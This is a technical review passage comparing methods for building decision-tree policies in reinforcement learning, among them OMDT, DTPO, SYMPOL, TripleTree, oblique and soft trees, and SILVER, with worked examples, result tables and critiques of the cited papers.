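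The number of possible trees rises very quickly. In one task, an agent must reach a goal on a slippery frozen lake of 4 by 4 squares without falling into a hole, with six possible tests and four actions. A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves, so there are 6⁷ × 4⁸, or about 18 billion, possible trees. For a stock-ordering task with 100 actions, Vos and Verwer put the number at 10³⁰.

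### Pruning with a check on the return

CART's usual pruning removes the splits that do least for impurity, without ever running the policy. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic compare two rules of this kind, which cut by depth or by impurity, with a method that tests the policy after each cut:

```
repeat:
    run the tree and count the visits to each node
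    remove the k least-visited nodes
    merge any split whose two leaves have the same action
    run the smaller tree and measure its return
    if the return is below the floor:
        undo the cut and try each half of the k nodes separately
```

The floor is

floor = min( max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), R_original − Δ )

where Δ is the most that one cut may lose and Φ is the lowest return acceptable overall. Suppose the original tree earns 480, Δ is 20 and Φ is 400. The first cut must leave a return of at least 460. If the smaller tree earns 465, the next one needs only 445, so small losses can add up until the return reaches 400. The last term matters when a cut happens to raise the return to 500. Without it, the next tree would need 480, but with it, 460 is still enough.

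Ringer and Tokic started from trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Checking the return worked better than the other two rules in most of their tasks. In cart-pole, the final cut reduced a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of return. The results for a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power were less regular:

| Leaves | Return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | ± 96 |
| 126 | 164 | ± 150 |
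| 116 | 138 | ± 164 |
| 32 | 206 | ± 91 |
| 29 | 185 | ± 131 |

The network scored 262. A tree with 32 leaves reached the usual passing mark of 200, but one with 116 leaves did not. Removing splits may have helped, but the scores vary so widely that some of the difference is probably luck, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. Running the 32-leaf tree on new episodes would show how much of its lead is real.

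Pruning also can't recover performance lost when the tree was extracted from the network. In half-cheetah, the unpruned tree earned 5,023 against the network's 8,898. Ringer and Tokic did not compare their trees with VIPER's.

Cutting the least-visited splits can remove rare but vital ones, as impurity pruning can. Measuring the return after each cut protects a split that rescues a falling pole only if the pole starts to fall in some of the test episodes. For a tree that describes a network, the same procedure could measure fidelity to the network instead of return.

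### Permitting more than one good action

The program dtControl 2+ε, by Kinská and colleagues, makes trees smaller by giving the tree-growing algorithm a choice of labels. Their smallest example amounts to two rooms side by side, each with an exit in its outer wall, and the agent only has to get out eventually.

| | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| In the left room | exit | right room |
| In the right room | left room | exit |

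A policy that always takes the nearest exit goes left in the left room and right in the right room. A tree that copies it exactly needs one split and two leaves. If both actions are allowed in the left room, a single "go right" leaf is enough for both rooms. An agent that starts on the left then takes one extra step, but it still always gets out.

Permitting every optimal action in every room can leave the agent stuck. Each action here has the best possible value, because the agent can still get out afterwards, so a tree could go right in the left room and left in the right room, and the agent would walk back and forth forever. To prevent this, dtControl 2+ε permits an action only if it has some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal. In this example, that rule alone would make the tree need the split again. So where all actions have the same value, the program also lets the tree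 choose at random, and a single leaf that does this eventually gets the agent out.

The program also removes states in which the choice hardly matters, and it accepts a small loss ε:

| V_tree − V_best | ≤ ε

Here V is the value from the starting state, such as the probability of reaching the goal. In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a place that needs repair, and it slides south 10% of the time. The older dtControl 2 needs 33 nodes to represent the best policy. Ignoring irrelevant states reduces this to 21 nodes without any loss, and allowing a loss of 0.001 reduces it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far side and then down. A reader can remember this route, though the robot is slightly more likely to slide into an obstacle.

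With a permitted loss of 0.01, the program found trees of at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 test problems, and 18 of those trees had a single node. Some of these problems need almost no decisions. In one protocol for passing tokens between computers, every policy succeeds with probability 1, so the choices recorded in dtControl 2's 1,317-node tree made no difference. The single-node trees also do well partly because the agent picks an action at random whenever the tree's action is unavailable.

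Kinská and colleagues did not compare their trees with VIPER's because, they said, VIPER gives no control over the loss. Their guarantee depends on an exact model that gives the probability of every outcome, which engineers often lack. An engineer with only a neural network could permit all actions whose Q-values are nearly equal, but errors in the Q-values would invalidate the guarantee. In either case, the tree no longer shows which of the permitted actions the original policy would have taken.

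### Searching for the best tree of a fixed depth

With an exact model, it is also possible to search for the best tree directly. OMDT (*optimal MDP decision trees*), the method behind the 2023 comparison with VIPER by Vos and Verwer, turns the task and the tree into one optimisation problem. Its main variable, x(s,a), is how often the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting less. The program maximises

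Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

where r(s,a) is the average reward for that action, subject to

Σ_a x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_s′,a P(s | s′,a) x(s′,a)

The left side counts departures from state *s*. The right side counts the episodes that start there, p₀(s), and the discounted arrivals from other states. So far, this is a standard way to find the best policy, with no limit on its complexity.

OMDT then adds yes-or-no variables for the tree. Each split must use exactly one test, each leaf must have exactly one action, and each state must follow the tests to a leaf. A last constraint connects the two parts:

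x(s,a) ≤ π(s,a) / (1 − γ)

π(s,a) is 1 if the tree takes action *a* in state *s* and 0 otherwise, so actions that the tree doesn't take get a frequency of zero. With γ = 0.99 the limit for the others is 100, which no frequency can exceed anyway.

As a general-purpose solver works on this problem, it tracks the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the reward any tree of that depth could get. When the best tree's reward equals the limit, the solver has proved that no tree of that depth is better. VIPER cannot prove this, even when it has found the best tree.

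Vos and Verwer compared the two methods on 13 tasks, with trees of depth 3 and up to two hours per run. In the table, 0 is the return of random play and 1 is that of the best policy of any size:

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR (rewards depend on two variables in combination) | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
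| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Restarting computers, network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT did better than VIPER in eight of the 13 tasks, tied in three and did worse in two. It proved its tree optimal in seven tasks. VIPER was copying the best possible policy in every task, so poor teachers can't explain its low scores. On the largest lake, VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves for the right-hand side, which the teacher often crosses but an agent following the small tree never reaches. That agent walked into holes on the left.

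In eight of the tasks, seven splits were enough for a tree to perform nearly as well as the best policy of any size. But the search gets slow as tasks grow. It took two seconds on the smallest lake, but after two hours on tic-tac-toe it still hadn't matched a tree that VIPER produced in 21 seconds.

SPOT, by Xiong and colleagues, is designed for larger tasks and works in rounds. In each round, it holds the values of states under the current tree fixed, searches for the tree that would do best if those values were right, and then recalculates the values for the new tree. Within a round the states no longer depend on each other, so the search needs to branch only on the tree's tests and leaf actions, and several processors can share the work.

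Finding the best tree in every round does not guarantee the best tree overall. Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT reaches an optimal solution if a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy. A small tree often can't represent one, and a careful search is most needed in those cases.

The paper compares SPOT only with OMDT, not with VIPER, on nine tasks of up to 7,958 states, with trees of depth 3 and an hour per run. SPOT did slightly better in five tasks and worse in four. Starting from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes helped greatly in one task, a network protocol called FireWire, where the score rose from OMDT's 0.05 to 0.64. It hurt in the tiger task, where the score was 0.65 against 0.81 for OMDT. In another protocol, the score rose from 0.0005 to 0.003, which the paper reports as a gain of 506%, though both scores are close to random play. In tic-tac-toe, where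 a tree with eight leaves can't include a move for each of the nine squares, SPOT and OMDT both scored about −1, far worse than random play.

### Training the tree on reward

A tree can also learn by trial and error, as a network does, without an exact model of the environment. Such a tree is not trained to imitate a network, so its branches explain only its own actions, as with the trees found by OMDT and SPOT. Trial-and-error methods may use a neural network to estimate values during training, but they discard it afterwards.

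Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by many small adjustments, but a tree changes in jumps. DTPO (*decision tree policy optimization*), from the 2024 paper by Vos and Verwer, therefore grows a new tree in every round. It begins with a single leaf that gives each action the same probability. DTPO runs the tree for 10,000 steps and estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. If a push to the left went well in some state, the target probability for that push might rise from 50% to 60%. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm then fits a new tree to all the targets. DTPO keeps this tree if it improves the training objective, and repeats the process 1,500 times. At the end, each leaf takes its most probable action.

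With at most 16 leaves per tree, the average returns over three runs were:

| Task | VIPER's teacher | VIPER | DTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 306 | 367 | 494 |
| Pendulum | −154 | −207 | −628 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 0 | 0 | 49.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

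VIPER had the higher average in 10 of the 17 tasks. It did worst where its teacher had failed to learn the task, as in navigation and the tiger game. Where the teacher was good, VIPER usually kept most of the return, but in tic-tac-toe its small tree did worse than DTPO's even though the teacher played almost perfectly. The results also depended on the size of the tree. The methods performed about equally well with 128 leaves, but VIPER was better on Pendulum with 8 or 16 leaves, and with 16 or more, DTPO was better at swinging a hanging pole upright.

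SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, keeps one tree and adjusts it gradually. A threshold test is a step, and a step is flat on both sides, so its slope gives no hint about which way to move the threshold. SYMPOL writes the test as a rounded smooth curve:

test = round( 1 / (1 + e^(τ − sⱼ)) )

Here sⱼ is the variable and τ is the threshold. With a pole angle of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.02, the curve gives 0.507, which rounds to 1, or "above the threshold". The tree always acts on the rounded answer. When SYMPOL calculates how to improve the tree, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve, about 0.25 here. It chooses the variable for each split in a similar way, by adjusting a score for every variable and using the one with the highest score. The tree therefore has ordinary tests throughout training, so it needs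 no later conversion that could lower its return.

Changing a test near the root can send many states down different branches, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL counters this by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on and by basing each update on larger batches.

Marton and colleagues report that SYMPOL's trees have 50 nodes on average, compared with 1,000 for VIPER. This comparison exaggerates SYMPOL's size advantage, because VIPER's large trees come from other tasks and were built to be verified by computer. In Marton and colleagues' own experiments, the VIPER trees had depths of 5 and 8, which limited them to 63 and 511 nodes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) restates the results and identifies Lunar Lander and a pendulum with continuous force as the tasks where SYMPOL most clearly outperformed other tree methods. The standard in Lunar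 Lander was low, since VIPER's trees crashed at both depths.

### Paying to ask a question

Topin and colleagues instead made building the tree part of the task. In an *iterative bounding MDP* (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks), the agent chooses what to do knowing only a lower and an upper limit for each variable in the state. It can also ask a question about the state, for a small penalty.

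In cart-pole, the limits start at their widest. The agent might take a penalty of 0.01 to test whether the angular velocity is above 0. If it is, the lower limit for angular velocity becomes 0. The agent might then take another 0.01 penalty to test the angle, and push right. After the push, all the limits return to their widest values and the agent starts testing again in the next state. A higher penalty discourages long series of tests, so it favours shallow trees.

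A neural network can learn this game, and its policy is exactly a tree because the policy depends only on the limits. To write the tree down, a program gives the network the widest limits and makes the question it outputs the root. The program then follows both possible answers, repeating the process on each branch until the network outputs a real action, which becomes a leaf.

Topin and colleagues tested the idea on a road with three lanes, two of which have potholes. The third is safe but earns 10% less. When they limited the depth of the trees, VIPER still trained its trees to copy a teacher that steered around the potholes, and the trees hit many of them. The trees trained on reward used the safe lane when they were too shallow to avoid the potholes, and earned more. In cart-pole with trees of depth 2, VIPER scored the maximum of 200, and the trees trained on reward scored between 199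 and 200.

Kohler and colleagues could not reproduce the cart-pole result. They tried many settings, partly because the original paper does not explain how it limited tree depth. At the best settings, the method averaged 139 with PPO and 53 with a deep Q-network. It sometimes found good trees, scoring up to 175, but the trees it found most often always pushed in the same direction or endlessly repeated the same test. Imitation with VIPER or DAgger consistently found good trees, including one that scored 200.

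They trace the failures to *partial observability*, meaning that the agent must act without seeing the whole state. Before its first question, every state looks the same to the agent. The value of asking that question is therefore an average over all the states the agent might be in, and this average shifts whenever the agent changes its behaviour elsewhere in the tree. Q-learning updates one value at a time and works poorly when each update alters the others. Acting at random can also look better than asking. In the four-cell grid, an agent that flips a coin between right and down reaches the goal without incurring the penalty for asking a question. Finding the best non-random policy that uses only the current limits, with no memory of earlier states, is NP-hard in general, even with an exact model.

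In that grid, Q-learning found the best one-test tree in only 3% of runs. When the agent could see the state, Q-learning found the best policy in 50% of runs. Topin and colleagues had tried to ease the problem by giving the agent a second value estimate during training, based on the full state. This helped in the grid, but success was still rare. Kohler and colleagues also tested a task in which actions don't affect the next state, which makes it an ordinary classification problem. Hiding the state does no harm there, and reinforcement learning reliably found the best tree. That task is also easier in other ways, so comparing hidden and visible states in the same grid gives stronger evidence.

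Kohler and colleagues recommend using imitation or training trees whose shape is fixed in advance, as SYMPOL does. SYMPOL and DTPO both avoid this problem because they treat the whole tree, including its tests, as one function of the full state. The agent therefore never has to learn when to run a test.

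## Would other kinds of split give more meaningful branches?

At each split, CART compares one variable with a threshold, choosing the test that best separates the network's actions. Some other methods choose splits by what happens after the action. Others combine several variables in one test, or first find the network's decision boundary and then fit a rule to it. Each change gives a branch a different meaning, but usually makes the tree larger or harder to read.

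### Splitting where the reward changes

U-Tree and CQI, the method introduced in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, both begin with a single leaf for all states. U-Tree splits a leaf to represent the Q-values better, while CQI splits one only if the agent can expect to earn enough extra reward. For each possible split, CQI calculates

gain = f × [ v₁ (Q₁ − Q) + v₂ (Q₂ − Q) ]

Here f is how often the agent reaches the leaf, and v₁ and v₂ are the shares of those visits in each group. Q₁ and Q₂ are the highest Q-values in the two groups, and Q is the leaf's current Q-value for the action the agent just took.

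Suppose a cart-pole leaf contains every state in which the pole leans right. Half of the visits are to small leans, where a push to the right has a value of 90, and half are to large leans, where its value is only 20. The leaf gives that push the average value, 55. U-Tree would separate small leans from large ones because 55 is far from both true values. CQI would not make this split, because the agent would push right in both groups and so would gain no value from it: ½(90 − 55) + ½(20 − 55) = 0.

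If a push to the left were worth 90 for large leans and 20 for small ones, both actions would average 55 over the leaf. The bracket would then come to 35, which would favor a split under CQI. CQI therefore splits where a different action becomes better. U-Tree splits where the agent's prospects change, so an engineer who wants to know where danger begins would learn more from it.

CQI makes a split when the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly until a split happens and then jumps back up, which gives the new leaves time to learn their Q-values. The paper compares CQI with the Pyeatt method, which splits a leaf when the recent changes in its Q-values seem to come from two different distributions. The task is to steer a simulated robot around obstacles to a goal, and the figures are averages over ten runs:

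| Method | Nodes | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt method | 194.2 | −75.7 |
| CQI, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.6 |
| CQI, tuned for small size | 7 | −27.2 |

Nine of the ten seven-node trees learned the task, with an average reward of −18.8, so three splits were nearly always enough. When the Pyeatt method had to produce trees of about 20 nodes, its reward fell to −103.

However, CQI's published formula uses the action the agent has just taken, which is sometimes chosen at random for exploration. In the first example above, suppose the agent pushes left, which is worth 15 on average in that leaf. The bracket becomes ½(90 − 15) + ½(20 − 15) = 40, although pushing right is still best in both groups. Some of CQI's splits may therefore separate states where the same action is best. CQI also tries only a few thresholds per variable (three in the settings that earned the most reward),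 so a threshold shows only roughly where the best action changes.

U-Tree and CQI both learn their own policies, so their branches don't describe a network. Applying either method's splitting rule to a network would require the network's Q-values, as computing VIPER's weights does.

### Mixing action, value and movement

Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TripleTree*, designed a splitting rule for describing an agent from the outside. An observer needs only a record of states, actions and rewards in the order they occurred. From this record, TripleTree calculates two more numbers for every step. The *value* is the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, and the *derivative* is the change in each variable between this state and the next. TripleTree then scores a split by

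score = θ_A (ΔI_A / I_A) + θ_V (ΔI_V / I_V) + θ_D (ΔI_D / I_D)

I_A is the impurity of the actions at the root, and ΔI_A is how much the split lowers the action impurity at its node. The other two terms are defined the same way for values and derivatives, with variance as the measure of impurity. Dividing by the root's impurity puts the three terms on a common scale. The user chooses the weights θ, and setting θ_A = 1 and the other weights to zero gives the splitting criterion of an ordinary CART tree.

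An invented example with 100 cart-pole states shows how the regions differ. In 40 of them, the pole leans left, the agent pushes left and the value is 90. In another 40, the pole leans slightly right, the agent pushes right and the value is again 90. In the last 20, the pole leans more than 8 degrees right, the agent pushes right and the value is 10.

| Split | Action impurity removed | Value impurity removed |
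|---|---|---|
| Pole angle at 0 degrees | 100% | 17% |
| Pole angle at 8 degrees | 17% | 100% |

A tree that uses only actions splits at 0 degrees and stops, because each leaf then contains only one action. Its right-hand leaf mixes safe states with dangerous ones. If value has any weight, TripleTree splits at both 0 and 8 degrees and gets a separate region for the falling pole. But the user's weights determine which split comes first, so the root isn't necessarily the agent's most basic distinction. When θ_D is zero, the root splits at 0 degrees if θ_A is larger than θ_V, and at 8 degrees if θ_V is larger.

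Each leaf also records where the agent goes next. If the agent enters the falling-pole region 20 times and 15 of those visits end the episode, the leaf shows a 75% chance of failure. A tree fitted only to actions lacks this information.

Bewley and Lawry measured how much mixing the three criteria worsens a tree's predictions in a simple driving task. A vehicle on a straight road between two walls can accelerate slightly to the left or right. They computed the best policies for four versions of the reward, recorded 10,000 steps of each and grew trees of up to 200 leaves. A tree that used only one criterion always predicted the corresponding quantity best. With equal weights, the largest trees predicted actions and movements almost as well as the specialised trees did, but their value predictions remained noticeably worse. The equal-weight trees also needed more leaves to reach similar accuracy,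 and for actions and movements the gap was widest at around 50 to 100 leaves, which is already more than most people would want to read.

The recorded value is what the agent went on to earn, so it doesn't show what another action would have earned. A pole that can no longer be saved has a low value even though the choice of push doesn't matter. Time limits also distort the recorded value. Ten steps before a cart-pole episode reaches its 500-step limit, even a balanced pole has a value of about 10, compared with nearly 100 early in the episode. An engineer would have to drop or correct those last steps, or the tree might treat the approaching time limit as danger.

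Bewley and Lawry take their idea of a meaningful region from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. In his theory of conceptual spaces, the building blocks of abstract thought are convex regions (regions without dents or holes) whose members are similar in some important way. Every leaf of an ordinary tree is a box, and boxes are convex, so the theory supports CART's leaves as much as TripleTree's, unless similarity in value and movement matters more to people than similarity in action.

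### One test for several variables

An oblique split tests a weighted sum:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≤ τ

A single test of this kind can draw the diagonal boundary that took a staircase of 50 leaves to approximate with 1% disagreement. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, compared oblique trees with CART trees on seven control tasks. They used a loop much like DAgger, in which the best tree so far plays and the network labels 1,000 of the states it reaches. The table shows the smallest depth at which each kind of tree reached the passing mark:

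| Task | CART | Oblique |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 1 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down | over 10 | 7 |
| Lunar Lander | over 10 | 2 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 1 |
| Mountain Car with continuous force | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 7 | 5 |

Comparing the trees by depth overstates how much easier the shallower one is to read. The Lunar Lander tree has only three splits, but each has eight weights and a threshold, so the tree contains 31 numbers, including its four actions. Following one decision takes 16 multiplications, whereas a CART tree of depth 10 takes at most ten comparisons.

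Engelhardt and colleagues accept that people find such rules hard to interpret, because a sum of different physical quantities has no direct physical meaning. Their cart-pole tree has a single test:

4.904 × position − 0.183 × velocity + 19.150 × angle + 1.520 × angular velocity ≤ −0.0003

This rule is easier to read than it looks. Dividing the last two terms by 19.15 gives angle + 0.08 × angular velocity, which is the angle the pole would reach in 0.08 seconds at its present speed. The main part of the rule therefore tests which way the pole will be leaning a moment from now, and the cart's position adjusts the result. The cart's velocity can be left out, since Engelhardt and colleagues set its weight to zero and the return did not change.

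They found this by varying one weight at a time and measuring the return. The angle mattered most in this rule and also had the largest weight, but in many other splits the most important variable did not have the largest weight. A reader can't rank the variables by weight alone, partly because the weights depend on the units.

A slanted boundary can also reflect the physics of the task. In Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a rod upright and hold it there, the root of one tree tests roughly whether the angular velocity is above −5.3 times the angle. After the swing-up, the rod stays close to this line until it comes to rest. Engelhardt and colleagues compare the line with the speed a freely swinging rod would need at each angle to stop exactly upright. For small angles, their energy equation gives about −3.9 times the angle, although they print a smaller figure because of an algebra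 error. The tree's line is about a third steeper than the one for free motion. An axis-aligned tree would need many steps to approximate it.

Oblique splits are less stable, however. The algorithm starts from random cuts, and its results varied so much that Engelhardt and colleagues grew ten trees each time and kept the one with the highest return. That is a good way to find a tree to replace the network, but if the tree is meant to describe the network, it would be more useful to know whether the ten trees had similar root splits.

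### Soft splits and the cost of hardening them

A *soft* tree replaces the yes-or-no answer with a proportion. In the version that Silva and colleagues trained, the share of a state that goes down the first branch is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·s − φ)))

where w·s is a weighted sum of the variables, φ is the threshold and α controls how sharp the change is. The tree's output is the average of all its leaves, weighted by the share that reaches each one. Small changes to the weights produce small changes in the output, so reinforcement learning can train the whole tree gradually, as it trains a network. But no state follows just one branch, so there is no single sequence of tests to read.

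Silva and colleagues convert the trained tree into an ordinary one. At each split they keep only the variable with the largest weight, divide the threshold by that weight and make the answer a plain yes or no. Each leaf then takes its most probable action.

Suppose a soft split tests angle + 0.9 × angular velocity against 0.1, with α = 10. A state with an angle of 0.05 and an angular velocity of 0.2 has a sum of 0.23, so 79% of it goes down the first branch. The converted test checks only whether the angle is above 0.1, so the whole state goes down the other branch. Which variable the conversion keeps also depends on the units. If the angle were in degrees, its weight would shrink to about 0.017, and the conversion would keep the angular velocity instead.

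The conversion had very different effects on the average return in different tasks:

| Task | Soft tree | Hard tree | Soft list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

In cart-pole, the hard tree scores almost as well as the soft tree. In Lunar Lander, it scores 186 points less, and the soft tree was already well short of the 200 that counts as a good landing. The hard trees still score better in all four tasks than ordinary trees fitted to the best agent's recorded choices, so converting a soft tree to a hard one can be a reasonable way to get a policy. But the hard tree is a poor explanation of the soft tree, because the large drop in Lunar Lander shows that the two act differently in situations that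 affect the score.

Some of the converted trees are easy to understand. In the wildfire task, two drones have to stay above fires that spread from the south-east to the north-west. The hard tree checks the distances to the north and west and never outputs a move south or east. A reader can connect those tests to the way the fire moves.

### Starting from the network's boundary

SILVER, the method behind the cart-pole formulas of Li and colleagues, tries to find where the network changes its action. For each recorded state, it first calculates every variable's Shapley value, which shows how much that variable contributed to the choice of action. It then sorts each state's list of Shapley values into one of as many clusters as there are actions, and looks for points about equally far from the centres of two clusters. Finally, it fits a line through the states those points came from.

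SILVER's formula for a cart-pole network trained with DQN, tabulated earlier, pushes right if 0.5 × position + 0.687 × velocity + 1.09 × angle + angular velocity + 0.018 is at least 0, and left otherwise. It scored the maximum of 500 in all ten test episodes, and the single oblique test of Engelhardt and colleagues also reaches 500. Yet relative to the angular velocity, the oblique test weights the angle about 12 times as heavily as SILVER's formula does, and its coefficient for the cart's velocity has the opposite sign. The two rules come from different networks, so each could describe its own network accurately. But a perfect score isn't evidence that either does, since very different rules can keep the pole up. Li and colleagues report returns and don't measure how often their formulas agree with the networks.

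The two methods agree better in Mountain Car. SILVER's formula for a DQN network and the one-test oblique tree both come close to "push right if the car is moving right". Their velocity thresholds differ by at most 0.006, while velocity itself ranges from −0.07 to 0.07. SILVER's formulas for the other two networks can't be correct as printed, because both would push right in every state the task allows, and the car's engine is too weak to climb the hill that way. The formulas may apply to rescaled variables.

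#### Is the boundary unique?

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that a unique boundary separates the actions in the space of Shapley values. It relies on the Shapley values for a state adding up to the policy's output minus its average output. For a policy that outputs an action, the proof treats the action's label as a number.

Suppose left is labelled 0 and right is labelled 1, and the agent chooses each in half of the states. The average label is 0.5, so the Shapley values add up to −0.5 in every "left" state and 0.5 in every "right" state. In the proof, the boundary is where they add up to the average label plus half the gap between the labels, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This is above both groups, 1.5 from the "left" states and 0.5 from the "right" states, although the two distances are supposed to be equal in the proof. With labels of −1 and 1, the formula again gives 1, which is exactly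 the sum in the "right" states.

The error is easy to fix by placing the plane midway between the groups, where the sum equals the midpoint of the two labels minus the average label, which is 0 in both examples. But the corrected plane reveals very little about the policy. The sum differs between "left" and "right" states because it was calculated from the label, so the plane would exist for any policy that uses both actions. It also doesn't show where in the original variables the network switches. No state of such a policy lies on the plane, so SILVER has to use recorded states that happen to be near the middle.

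#### Many actions

With more than two actions, the Shapley values depend on how the actions are numbered. If left is 0, staying still is 1 and right is 2, then left is twice as far from right as from staying still. Renumbering the actions changes these distances, although the policy is the same. Calculating Shapley values for the probability of each action would avoid this, but each state would then have a separate list of values for each action.

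*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends SILVER to games with many actions and describes another difficulty that arises there. A point between the clusters can only separate one action from the other when there are two actions, but when there are nine it may be close to several clusters at once, and its position no longer shows which action the network would take. The extended method keeps the clusters but labels each boundary point with the network's action there, then fits a tree to the labelled points.

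The method uses one point for each pair of actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 points, however many states the 1,000 recorded episodes contain. With so few points, the thresholds are bound to be imprecise. If 36 values were spread evenly between 0 and 25,000, neighbouring values would be about 700 apart, and a threshold anywhere in the gap would separate them equally well.

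Many of the points also seem not to have been on the intended boundaries. For the PPO network in Ms. Pac-Man, the 36 labels included only four of the nine actions. Ten of the 36 pairs consist entirely of the other five actions, so if each cluster really stood for one action, the network chose neither action of the pair at those ten points. Even a point on the right boundary gets only one label, so the tree has no matching example from the other side.

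ReShap, the later method by Qian and colleagues, drops the boundary points and uses every recorded state. This gives CART far more examples on both sides of a real boundary and avoids relying on clusters that may not match the actions. But it also returns to ordinary behaviour cloning, so the splits no longer come from trying to locate the network's boundary.

Shapley values can also require a lot of computation. An exact calculation covers every subset of the variables, which means 16 subsets for the four variables in cart-pole and 65,536 for the 16 features in Ms. Pac-Man. Beechey and Simsek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as an obstacle to using these explanations and propose a faster approximation.

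### Regions without a tree

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) replaces the tree with a Voronoi partition, in which each state belongs to the region of the nearest reference state. Within each region, a linear formula approximates the network's action. The algorithm adds a reference state where the local formula's error becomes too large, and merges neighbouring regions whose formulas are nearly the same.

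Within each region, therefore, one simple formula is good enough, which is useful to know about a network with continuous actions. But the borders don't mark where a formula stops working. The new reference state goes where the old formula failed, and the border falls halfway between the old and new reference states, so it can run through an area where the old formula was still accurate.

Deproost and colleagues tested two tasks with two variables each. In one, an agent has to reach a corner of a square while avoiding a pit in the middle. The partitions had an average return of 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the network, and the agent sometimes fell into the pit. Their printed example has 13 regions with two formulas each, one for each direction of movement. In Mountain Car with continuous force, a partition with 32 regions represents the network, and the method's average return of 93.5 is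 about the same as the network's. An oblique tree by Engelhardt and colleagues scored 94.2 on the same task with a single test, so a good policy needs far fewer than 32 regions. The 32 regions may still describe the network's finer variations in force better than one test can.

Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the regions are hard to interpret, because each one's shape depends on the positions of its neighbours. They say a future version should instead define regions along the axes of the variables, as rule-based methods do. The regions would then be boxes, as in an ordinary decision tree.

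### Better variables

Changing the variables can make a plain axis-aligned split more meaningful. The Pong trees by Delfosse and colleagues test relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two paddles. In the raw coordinates this is an oblique split, because it subtracts one height from another. It is easy to read because both heights have the same unit and their difference has a familiar name. Similarly, an engineer working on cart-pole could define a new variable, "pole angle in 0.08 seconds", and a single threshold on it could capture much of the distinction that the oblique test makes.

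This requires someone to choose the variables, and a tree can't reveal an agent's reliance on anything they leave out.

*SkillTree*, by Wen and colleagues (2024), changes the leaves so that a branch can end in a short learned behaviour, called a skill, instead of a list of joint forces. It is designed for long robot-arm tasks, where a separate leaf for every joint movement would make the tree enormous. The agent first learns a limited set of skills, and a tree then chooses among them. A neural network still carries out the chosen skill, so the tree explains only why the arm began that movement.

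### Do people find these regions more meaningful?

No published experiment seems to have shown people trees that split the same policy in different ways and compared what they understood. Engelhardt and colleagues explicitly leave out human evaluation and assume that simple formulas and few parameters are enough. *Conservative Q-Improvement* assumes that smaller trees are easier to interpret, citing chess experts who struggled with a program whose explanations took the form of a very large tree. The example supports keeping trees small, but doesn't show that splits chosen by reward are more meaningful than splits chosen by action. The user studies by Silva and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues didn't compare types of split either.

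Which splits are more meaningful probably depends on what people need to know. CART chooses its splits to sort actions, so they are a natural choice for predicting the next action. TripleTree's regions should be more useful for recognising when the agent is in trouble, because they also separate good outcomes from bad ones. Researchers could test this by giving one group a CART tree and another group a TripleTree tree of the same size for the same network, then asking both groups to predict the agent's next action and to recognise when it is in trouble.
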